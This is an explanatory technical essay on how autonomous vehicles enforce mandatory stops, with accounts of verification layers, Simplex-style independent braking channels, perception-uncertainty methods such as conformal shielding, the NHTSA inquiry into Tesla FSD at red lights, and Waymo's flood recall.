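1. The car begins in a safe state and holds a verified fail-safe trajectory, such as one that stops in its lane.
2. The planner proposes a new trajectory. The verifier takes the first short piece of it and adds a new fail-safe trajectory that starts where the piece ends.
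3. The verifier works out everywhere that other road users could be during that time and checks that the car stays clear of them.
4. If the combination passes, the car drives the short piece and stores the new fail-safe trajectory. If it fails, the planner adapts its proposal. If no version passes, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it stored earlier.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 35 mph, each piece lasts half a second (7.8 metres) and the fail-safe trajectory brakes at 4 m/s² (30.4 metres). To drive another piece at full speed and still stop before the line, the car needs 38.2 metres. The proposal to do so passes at 44.4 metres from the line but fails one piece later, at 36.6 metres. If the planner has no other proposal that passes, the car carries out its stored stop and comes to rest 6.2 metres before the line. Even a faulty planner that kept proposing full speed could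 not take the car through the light, provided that the verifier's input correctly showed the light as red.

Designers must choose how hard the car should brake in the reserved stop. Gentle braking takes longer, so the verifier has to predict further ahead, and other road users can reach more places in that time. From 35 mph, a stop takes 3.9 seconds at 4 m/s² and 2.2 seconds at 7 m/s². A pedestrian who may move at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 7.8 metres of their starting point by the end of the gentler stop, or within 4.5 metres by the end of the harder one. Reserving the gentler stop therefore blocks more proposals and makes the car more hesitant. *Tackling Occlusions* used 4 m/s² in its evaluation as a compromise.

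Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known tests, reported in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. They aim for "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Their verifier sits between an existing planner and the vehicle, and they tested it in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the news site Inverse, the vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not account for other traffic.

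That is strong evidence that the layer can restrain a bad planner. It is weaker evidence of useful driving, since a planner that ignores other cars would presumably trigger the fallback often. Althoff's university, TUM (2020), quotes him as saying that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in the simulations. This is encouraging, but he gives no figures and is one of the method's inventors. Replays of recorded traffic are also limited because the recorded drivers usually can't react when the tested vehicle brakes.

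The legal guarantee also has a gap because it assumes that people follow the traffic rules. It doesn't cover someone who crosses where the law forbids it unless the designers widen that assumption. The woman in the Tempe crash was crossing outside any crosswalk. For mandatory stops, designers can include such crossings in the verifier's predictions, but the verifier will then reject more plans on streets where pedestrians stand near the kerb.

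### Safety layers over learned planners

A learned planner may contain no explicit stopping rule, so developers often put one of these layers after it. The layer can delete an unsafe proposal, alter it or replace it with a stopping maneuver held in reserve. None of this requires information about how the network produced the proposal.

In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions. The system then uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the car could reach, to find those that fit both the chosen action and the traffic rules. It prepares fail-safe solutions in parallel, each ending in a state that stays safe indefinitely.

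*SanDRA* checks for collisions against everywhere other vehicles might be, but it checks traffic rules that involve other vehicles against only their most likely trajectories. A car could therefore avoid a collision and still break a priority rule because another driver did something less likely. Stopping at a red light depends less on forecasts of other drivers, so a layer of this kind should be able to enforce it more firmly, as long as it has the correct state of the light.

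Waymo's hard backstop is a commercial layer of this kind. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, says it holds its learned models to fixed rules it calls invariants. Outsiders can't judge such claims without knowing how often the layer overrides the learned plan and how many mandatory stops the vehicle still misses.

A layer has a drawback whenever it blocks a plan that would have turned out well. With a view of only 20 metres, for example, the speed limits worked out earlier are 24 mph for a reserved stop at 4 m/s² and 30 mph for one at 7 m/s². Driving at the lower limit adds about 1.9 seconds to every 100 metres, but the harder stop gives passengers a rougher ride whenever the car uses it.

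Developers can measure the layer's drawbacks by running the same learned planner over the same routes with the layer on and off. They need to compare missed stops, journey times, hard braking and the number of proposals that the layer replaced. An average comfort score could hide the drawbacks, because a layer might leave 99% of a journey unchanged and brake sharply in the rest.

The layer also depends on its source of information about the light. If the network and the checker use the same mistaken detection, both will treat the light as green, and a separate braking system might be the only protection left.

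### The investigation of Tesla at red lights and rail crossings

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The evaluation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles with the supervised or beta versions. The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Those totals also cover cars that entered opposing lanes or used the wrong lane at a junction.

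For red lights, NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports. In each crash, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the problem may be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there.

At least some of the cars in the six crashes appear to have stopped completely before they drove into the junction. If they stopped for the red light, the software must have registered it. It may then have lost track of the light, mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or treated the red light like a stop sign. The car would behave the same way if a delay penalty grew until it outweighed the penalty for crossing. According to some complaints, the car did not detect and display the signal correctly,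 which suggests a perception failure in those cases.

Because a driver supervises FSD, NHTSA is also asking whether the car's unexpected actions leave an attentive driver enough time to intervene. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light.

The 2025 investigation also covers driving straight on from turn-only lanes, which was one of the reasons for Tesla's February 2023 recall of the beta software (NHTSA, 2024). This suggests that the recall remedy did not fully correct the behaviour.

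NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December after complaints had risen from 44 to 62, could help separate the possible causes. For every crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the system classified each signal, whether this conflicted with the map and what the car planned to do. The fault is in the planner or a later part of the system if the log records a red light and a plan to enter the junction, and in perception or the map if it records the red light as green.

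The December request also explicitly included violations at railway crossings in the alleged defect. The opening document had mentioned crossings only as a place where similar behaviour might occur. On 29 September, a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025) had urged the agency to investigate FSD's failure to detect crossings and respond to them safely.

Reports of the problem continued into 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, describes dashcam footage from the car journalist Lei Xing, who was using version 14.3.7 of the software. His car approached a crossing at 9 mph with the warning lights flashing and a train coming. It slowed but then tried to cross, and he braked. A car at that speed needs only about 4 metres to stop, assuming a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², so if the lights were visible on the approach, the car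 probably had enough room to stop. We can't tell from the footage whether the software failed to recognise the signal or recognised it and went anyway.

Tesla asked for more time to answer NHTSA. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, moved the deadline for explaining the system's design to 23 February. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. The records came from keyword searches, and many had nothing to do with traffic violations. In February NHTSA gave Tesla until 9 March to supply incident data, and in March it extended the deadline for answers on tests and software changes to 13 April.

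The red-light case still appeared to be open on 19 October 2026, when La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* listed the review of red-light incidents among the regulatory questions facing Tesla. NHTSA has announced no defect finding or recall in it. The case is separate from the investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA has upgraded to an engineering analysis, the next formal stage.

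Tesla has not publicly explained whether FSD treats stopping at a red light as a fixed rule, penalizes paths that run the light, or has only learned to stop from examples. It is also unclear which source FSD follows when the map and the cameras disagree, whether the traffic light on the driver's screen comes from the same data that determines the path, and whether a separate check can reject the network's chosen path. FSD has used an end-to-end network since version 12, but that doesn't rule out such a check.

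NHTSA's questions cover much of this, though the answers may remain confidential. In the poor-visibility investigation, Tesla asked the agency to withhold the marked parts of the company's response (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024).

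## Deciding whether to stop on an uncertain detection

A planner can enforce a stop only after the system has decided that there is something to stop for. Perception often provides only a probability, such as a 5% chance that a shape beside the road is a child or a 60% chance that a distant light is red, and the system must use it to decide whether to stop.

### The braking threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real. Braking for nothing has a cost $C_F$, which includes the jolt, the delay and the risk of a rear-end collision. Failing to brake for a real hazard has a cost $C_M$. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost is $(1-p)C_F$ for braking and $pC_M$ for carrying on. The car should therefore brake when

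$$pC_M > (1-p)C_F, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold for stopping is 1%. A truck close behind might make a false stop ten times as bad, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. Outside a school, designers might rate a miss as 999 times as bad as a false stop, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

This calculation determines only whether the system treats the hazard as real. Once $p$ passes the threshold, the planner can still apply the stop as a hard constraint.

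### False alarms at ten frames a second

A detector that processes ten frames a second processes 36,000 an hour. If it reports a non-existent hazard in 0.1% of them, a car that braked for every report would brake for nothing 36 times an hour. Reducing this to once in 100 hours would require an error rate of one in 3.6 million frames.

Real emergencies are rare, so most alarms from this detector are false. Suppose that in ten hours of driving, the detector catches the one real emergency and raises 360 false alarms. The probability that any one alarm is real is then 1 in 361, or 0.28%. That is below the 1% threshold, so the car should not brake for an alarm from a single frame, even though missing an emergency is 99 times worse than braking unnecessarily.

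Waiting for a second frame delays confirmation by only a tenth of a second. If errors are independent from frame to frame, false alarms that last two frames occur on average only 0.36 times in ten hours, and the probability that a two-frame alarm is real rises to 74%. But if each false detection has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the same 36 false frames an hour form 18 separate episodes, nine of which reach a second frame. Over ten hours that makes 90 false alarms for one real emergency, so the probability that a two-frame alarm is real is only 1.1%, barely above the threshold.

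A neural network's confidence score for a detection is therefore not enough to decide whether to stop. Engineers need to know how often detections with that score and duration turn out to be real in similar conditions.

### The flooded-road recall

Recall 26E026 concerns Waymo vehicles that detected a hazard but did not stop for it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an unoccupied vehicle that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, where it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the water swept the vehicle away in the San Antonio area, but dates the event to 21 April.

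The recall covers 3,791 units of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo defined the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, and left the cause field blank. The vehicle had detected the water, so a missed detection can't explain the event. The system may have estimated that the probability of deep water was below its threshold for stopping. Its designers may have set that threshold too high for fast roads, where a false stop is more dangerous, or they may have treated slowing down as a sufficient response.

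Slowing down is often a good response to weak evidence. It does little harm if nothing is there, and it makes a collision less severe if something is. The following example uses invented numbers to show why this reasoning fails for deep water.

| Action | No hazard | Pedestrian in the path | Impassable water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Continue at reduced speed | 0.2 | 10 | 90 |
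| Stop | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a possible pedestrian, reducing speed has the lowest expected cost when the probability is between 0.2% and 7.4%. For possible deep water, reducing speed is never the best choice, because water deep enough to carry a car away will do so at 15 mph as well as at 40. Reducing speed has a lower expected cost than continuing at full speed only above 2.2%, but stopping is better than reducing speed from 0.9% upwards.

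Driving slowly through shallow water is sensible, because the main danger there is loss of grip. Slowing down can also give the car more time to judge the depth, as long as it makes the final decision while it can still stop. With a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 40 mph must decide at least 49 metres before the water. At 15 mph it can wait until it is 9 metres away. If it still can't tell by then whether the water is passable, it should stop.

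### Restricting where the vehicles drive

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes as an interim remedy to keep its vehicles away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The remedy did not change how the vehicles decide whether to stop.

Waymo did not explain this choice, but it has practical advantages. The company could apply the restriction to the whole fleet within hours. Software that stops for deep water has to estimate the depth, but cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface. Engineers would also have to test that the new software did not stop for every puddle. Avoiding floods reduces the risk without solving either problem, but only if Waymo knows where the floods will be.

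On 20 May, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before Waymo's own operational triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a passenger said her Waymo had got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded church car park. Waymo told the newspaper that weather service alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer a question about floods that weather controls would not predict, such as those from a burst water main. After that week's storms, Waymo suspended service in six US cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

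Some vehicles may have made the opposite error by stopping unnecessarily. In early May, a Waymo blocked traffic on an Austin street, apparently because of water. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane crossed it without trouble. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Its cars had been blocking junctions, and one had stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). It is hard to judge which of these stops were unnecessary without knowing how deep the water was.

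NHTSA's recall letter to Waymo of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the final remedy as under development and requires the company to describe it in an amended report. After the Atlanta flood, Waymo said its engineers were still working on software for heavily flooded roads. Engadget wrote in November that Waymo had issued a software update for the problem, but NHTSA's letter describes the 20 April update as weather constraints and new maps.

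### Barrier functions with a margin for measurement error

Three research methods account for perception uncertainty in the stopping decision itself. The simplest to explain extends the control barrier function, which in its basic version treats the measured distance as exact. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) lists a measurement-robust version among earlier work on vision-based control.

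Suppose engineers know that the measured state $\hat x$ (the car's distance and speed) is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the true state $x$. The filter then requires the barrier condition to hold for every state that the car could be in:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } |x-\hat x| \le \varepsilon.$$

In practice, engineers replace this long list of conditions with a single one that has a safety margin, which grows with $\varepsilon$. For a stop line, if only the distance is uncertain, the margin is simply $\varepsilon$. The filter subtracts it from the measured distance $\hat d$:

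$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma\,(\hat d - \varepsilon - v^2/2b)}{v} - 1\right).$$

For a car travelling at 35 mph that measures 40 metres to the line, with $b$ = 4 m/s² and $\gamma$ = 1 per second, the basic filter requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s². If the distance measurement may be wrong by 3 metres, the minimum rises to 2.3 m/s². If the speed reading may also be 0.5 m/s too low, it rises to 2.9 m/s².

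The guarantee that the car never crosses the line requires that the distance error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, in addition to what the basic filter assumes about room and brakes. Suppose engineers measured the 3-metre limit in clear weather, but the system overstates the distance by 8 metres in fog. The car could then stop up to 5 metres past the line. Engineers could raise $\varepsilon$ to 8 metres, but the car would then brake earlier and stop further back in clear weather too.

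No value of $\varepsilon$ can compensate for a missed detection, because if perception does not report the pedestrian, there is no measured distance from which to subtract a margin.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts with the errors that the controller can tolerate and requires the perception system to stay within them.

Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph is set to brake at 7 m/s² when the measured distance to a pedestrian falls to 38.2 metres. With a half-second response, it needs 25.2 metres to stop, so it can tolerate a measurement that is up to 13 metres too long. One line of the contract would therefore require perception to report 38.2 metres or less when the pedestrian is really 25.2 metres away, and a test team can check this directly.

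A contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted perception outputs. The car stays safe if the contract meets two conditions. Conformance requires that the real perception system's output always falls within $M(x)$. Correctness requires that the controller keeps the car in a safe set of states whichever permitted output it receives. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing.

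On the road, a car's true state is unknown, so the software can't look it up in the contract directly. Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Their software estimates the set of true states that could have produced the perception system's report, picks the riskiest and controls the car as if that state were the real one. If the car ahead could be between 20 and 30 metres away, the software uses 20.

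They tested this only in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car had to follow another car and stay in its lane in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers. With perfect information, it completed all 54 safely. With camera-based detectors, it completed only the nine in clear weather. With the correction, it also completed 33 of the other 45, taking an average of 2.8% longer in those 33 than with perfect information.

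In the remaining 12 scenarios, the car still hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. In each, conformance failed because the estimated set did not always contain the true state. Nine of the 12 involved the same steering controller. Another controller completed every scenario with the correction, so the result depends on the controller as well as the perception system.

The researchers learned the sets from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather settings. On new data, the true state was inside the estimated set 91.2% of the time, but the safety proof requires it to be there every time. At ten frames a second, that is nearly one failure a second on average, although many are probably too small or too brief to matter.

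The method also works only if one possible state is clearly the riskiest, so that a safe response to it would be safe in all the others. When one car is following another, that state is usually the shortest possible distance between them. There may be no such state when a car has a possible pedestrian ahead and a truck close behind, because braking hard is the right response to a pedestrian but is dangerous if no one is there.

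### Conformal shielding

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single best answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In a common version, engineers run the network on labelled images held back from training and record how much probability it gave to the correct answer each time. Suppose the figure was at least 4% in 99% of the images. The system then keeps every answer that scores at least 4% on a new image. (The exact calculation includes a small correction for the number of images.)

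If the network rates a traffic light as 90% green, 7% red and 3% amber, the set contains green and red. A shield allows an action only if it is safe for every member of the set. Driving through the junction is unsafe if the light is red, so the car has to prepare to stop. It may drive on only when red is no longer in the set.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{true state is in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

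where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate. It assumes that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of conditions. It is also an average over that mix. If 5% of the images are from night driving, the system can reach 99% overall while covering 99.9% of daytime images and only 82% of night images. And even 99% leaves an average of one error every ten seconds at ten frames a second.

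*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to aircraft taxiing, using a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. A network used camera images to estimate which of 15 combinations of position and heading the robot was in, relative to the taxiway's centre line. The robot always moved forward and could go left, right or straight on. If no action was safe for every state in the set, the researchers counted the robot as stuck and ended the run.

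Calibration used 825 of the 5,500 images, or 15%. A program then used a model built from the network's measured errors to calculate the robot's chances of failing or completing a run within 30 steps. Adding the prediction sets generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, compared with a shield that used the network's top prediction. With 95% coverage, the robot was sometimes also more likely to complete a run. At 99% and above it was less likely to, because the larger sets left it stuck so often. A stuck car would presumably stop, so the extra safety would come with more false stops.

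The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state only for an agent with perfect perception that never gets stuck. If the shield accepts a risk of up to $\lambda$ for each action, the limit over $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest value tested, the limit after 30 steps is 96%, which is almost no protection. Keeping the limit below 1% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0003.

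The paper leaves the safety guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. Its calibration images show the robot in random positions, but a shielded robot avoids some positions and visits others more often. This changes the mix of images, so the coverage figure may no longer hold. The paper suggests collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating the process, but does not show that this restores the guarantee.

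### Conditions missing from the calibration data

Suppose engineers calibrated all three methods on dry and wet roads but never on a deep flood, and the perception system labels a deep flood as a wet road. The barrier function has no stop line to enforce, so its margin for distance error doesn't help. The perception contract covers distances and positions but not water depth, so the perception system can satisfy the contract even as the car drives into the flood. In conformal shielding, if the possible answers are "dry", "wet" and "shallow water", no set can contain the true state, and the shield may allow the car to continue.

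Adding "deep water" to the list of answers helps only if the engineers also collect images of it. A network trained on a few floods in daylight may assign almost no probability to deep water at night, and the 99% coverage figure from the original images does not measure how often that will happen.

Developers can add a separate check, with its own threshold, that stops the car when the current scene differs too much from the calibration data. If the threshold is too low, cars will stop in every heavy shower and block junctions, and if it is too high, they will treat a flood as an ordinary wet road.

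Limiting the operating scope makes all three guarantees more credible because it keeps the vehicle in conditions that engineers have measured. But the limit has to take effect before conditions change. In Atlanta, the water rose before the limit took effect.

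## Adding an independent system that can brake

A safety filter inside the main system cannot stop for a pedestrian whom perception has missed, because it checks each plan against perception's description of the scene. Developers can guard against this with an independent safety channel, a separate and simpler system that looks for hazards itself and can apply the brakes.

### The Simplex idea

Engineers can't prove that a large neural network will always drive safely, but they can prove a good deal about a small program with one narrow job. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, has a complex, unverified controller run the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor tracks how close the machine is to the edge of its safe region and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches that edge.

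Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph approaches a stopped truck. If the simple controller responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 25 metres to stop. The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge while the gap is larger than that, then switches to the simple controller, which brakes. The complex controller can make any mistake on the approach without the car hitting the truck, so engineers only have to verify the monitor and the braking routine. This version works only if the monitor has the truck's correct position.

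### Perception Simplex

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the monitor its own way to detect obstacles. They had looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in three the car had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path.

Their safety layer runs beside the main driving software and uses Depth Clustering, an older lidar algorithm that involves no machine learning. A lidar has a stack of lasers that point down at different angles. On a flat road, each beam lands further away than the one below it, and a line between the two points is level. If a beam hits an obstacle, the line tilts upwards. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the line's angle changes by more than a threshold, which the researchers set at 10 degrees.

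Because the rule is so simple, the researchers could work out which obstacles it must find. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. With illustrative values of $k = 0.03$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, the obstacle must be at least 0.4 metres tall at 10 metres and 0.7 metres tall at 20 metres.

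The guarantee holds only if the beams return to the sensor, at least one lands on the road in front of the obstacle, and the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it (about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar in one public dataset).

A regulator or developer can then set the height of the shortest obstacle that the car must detect. This height determines the distance within which detection is certain, and the car must be able to stop within that distance. Subtracting a safety margin gives the visible distance, which is used in the formula for a car with a limited view to calculate the speed limit. For an obstacle 0.75 metres tall and braking at 7.5 m/s², the researchers calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. This limit implies a visible distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres.

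That limit is based on an assumed response time of 0.01 seconds, which is optimistic because the safety layer's obstacle detection took up to 0.038 seconds in the researchers' measurements, and brakes need time to engage. With the half-second response time used earlier, the limit falls to about 32 mph.

Haze and fog can lower the speed limit further. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A lidar with a 100-metre range would then reach 10 metres in haze, which would limit the car to about 27 mph even with the optimistic response time. In dense fog it would reach 1 metre. The nearest beam in the simulation hit the road 3.9 metres away, so the lidar would detect no road surface and the guarantee would no longer hold.

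The safety layer caps the car's speed, but its only response to a missed obstacle is to brake to a full stop. It does this if its lidar algorithm finds an obstacle that the main system has not detected and that the car could hit before stopping. If the main system then detects the obstacle, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if a collision follows. In the paper's example, hitting a deer may be better than causing a worse crash with another vehicle.

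Perception Simplex therefore protects against missed objects but not against bad forecasts or decisions. The researchers attribute the survey's fourth crash, in Tempe, to a perception system that ignored the pedestrian's existence. But Uber's system tracked her until impact, so a check for missing objects would probably have found that she was already detected and not braked. She was also walking across the road, and the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

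The researchers tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk, counted frame by frame. An automatic check passed 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a split detection of one vehicle, which left no real misses. Even if all 7,565 had been separate trials, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 1 in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the 7,565 were the same object in successive frames.

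They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a vehicle in its lane. Below 17.71 m/s, the car with injected detection faults had the same outcomes as a car that braked from the start. Above that speed it collided more often.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for an obstacle in the next lane. It also stops where the main system could have steered around the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by letting the two layers exchange information.

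The car chooses each action as follows:

1. The main system proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it against its constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
2. If it fails, the safety layer sends the constraints, such as the location of the obstacle, to the main system and requests a new proposal.
3. If the new proposal passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

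The researchers prove that this procedure always selects an action that satisfies the constraints, given three assumptions:

- The check is sound, so every action that it passes really does satisfy the constraints.
- The car starts in a state where the safety layer has a safe action available, and taking that action always leads to another such state.
- The safety software is operating within its stated limits.

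The proof is short because the selected action either has passed a sound check or is the safety layer's own safe action. The assumptions are hard to satisfy, though. A car that is already too close to stop violates the second assumption, and a car in thick fog violates the third.

The safety layer also takes information from the main system, using its learned lane detection to sort obstacles. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally keep unverified machine-learning outputs out of a safety layer, so the paper sets conditions for using them.

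The learned function has to be independent of the obstacle detector that the safety layer protects, so neither can feed information to the other. The safety layer may not use a function that feeds the detector, such as a step that prepares its sensor data, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer. The paper also excludes functions that depend on the detector's output, because using them would create a loop that its analysis doesn't cover.

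Under these rules, the guarantee still holds when obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the car might place a missed truck in the next lane and only release the accelerator. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault causes an unsafe action directly, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of an unsafe action is $f_1$ under Perception Simplex and

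$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

under Synergistic Simplex. The paper calls the extra risk marginal but gives no measured values. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%, so a great deal depends on how rarely the two faults coincide. In the experiments, both outputs came from one end-to-end model, TransFuser++, working on the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds the other, but glare or fog could still spoil both.

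The main tests used the CARLA simulator in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, the researchers recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They put the obstacle either in the car's lane or in the next lane, close to the car's own, and ran each system ten times in each layout.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
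|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither Simplex version completed a route, because every run ended in an emergency stop. TransFuser++ can't accept outside constraints, so the researchers tested the use of such constraints separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) by changing lanes before it reached the braking zone.

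The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, but it comes from ten repetitions of a single layout with lane detection assumed to be correct. No experiment combined the two links in one car. Both layers use lidar, and the tests assumed that no sensor failed. As in Perception Simplex, the obstacles were static. This doesn't suit a street where a child may run across, but the researchers point out that it still suits motorways with separated carriageways, where the traffic ahead is moving away.

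### Stops that an obstacle detector cannot enforce

Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex both detect whether an obstacle exists. If the light is red but the junction is empty, there is no obstacle, so the safety layer doesn't stop the car. It may detect a school bus in the next lane, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the accelerator, whether or not the stop arm was out. The safety layer treats an officer standing at the roadside with a raised hand as an object outside the car's lane. A flooded road doesn't rise above its surroundings, so it doesn't meet the height condition.

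Rule-based perception can do slightly more by fitting simple shapes to clusters of sensor data. The fallback path described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. However, shape alone can't show whether a traffic light is red or green.

An independent channel for traffic lights would need its own camera and its own software for reading colours. Developers could give it a simple rule based on the map, so that the car stops wherever the map shows a traffic light unless the channel confirms a green. A missed light would then cause a needless stop instead of a collision. The map would not help with police officers, whose positions it does not show, or with school buses, which stop in many places, so for these stops the vehicle depends largely on its main perception system.

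### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye uses three subsystems instead of two. The primary proposes a path, the guardian checks whether that path is valid, and the fallback has its own path. If the guardian rejects the primary's path, the car follows the fallback's. Unlike a car using Perception Simplex, it can therefore respond to an error without stopping.

For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, this is the same as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them, and if they disagree, it follows the lidar. The three-part design also handles questions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs, where there might be no majority because all three subsystems give different answers.

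Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each of three subsystems fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the combined failure rate is of order $\varepsilon^2$. The combination fails only if two of the three are wrong, and there are three such pairs, so the rate is about $3\varepsilon^2$.

Having the channels vote reduces both missed stops and needless braking. The table compares ways of combining channels, assuming that they err independently and that each misses 1 in 1,000 real hazards and brakes needlessly in 1 in 1,000 encounters without a hazard.

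| The car brakes if | Missed hazards | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel detects a hazard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two channels does | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1,000 |
| At least two of three do | 3 in 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| Any of three does | 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 1,000 |

A Simplex channel that can brake alone belongs in the second row. It misses fewer hazards than the majority vote but brakes needlessly far more often. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports Mobileye's similar point about the last row, that letting any one of three sensors trigger the brakes triples the probability of unnecessary braking.

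The company also argues that developers should train the subsystems separately. In a simplified mathematical model, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz compare subsystems that are trained separately and then vote with one network trained on all the sensors at once. The single network relies on the sensors that are easy to learn from, and its error rate stays at $\varepsilon$ for a long time. The result supports keeping the subsystems separate, but the model is artificial and its errors are independent by construction.

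None of this helps much with detecting red lights. Radar and lidar do not measure the colour of a light, so all three subsystems would need cameras, and their failures would be less independent.

In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4, according to Mobileye (2026). The recommendation concerns how the company manages safety and does not measure how often the three subsystems fail together.

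### Ordinary emergency braking as a backstop

Many new cars already have automatic emergency braking, which uses a camera, a radar or both to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes. A developer could leave this separate system on while the ADS drives, which Uber did not do in Tempe. Its software usually comes from a different company, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the ADS.

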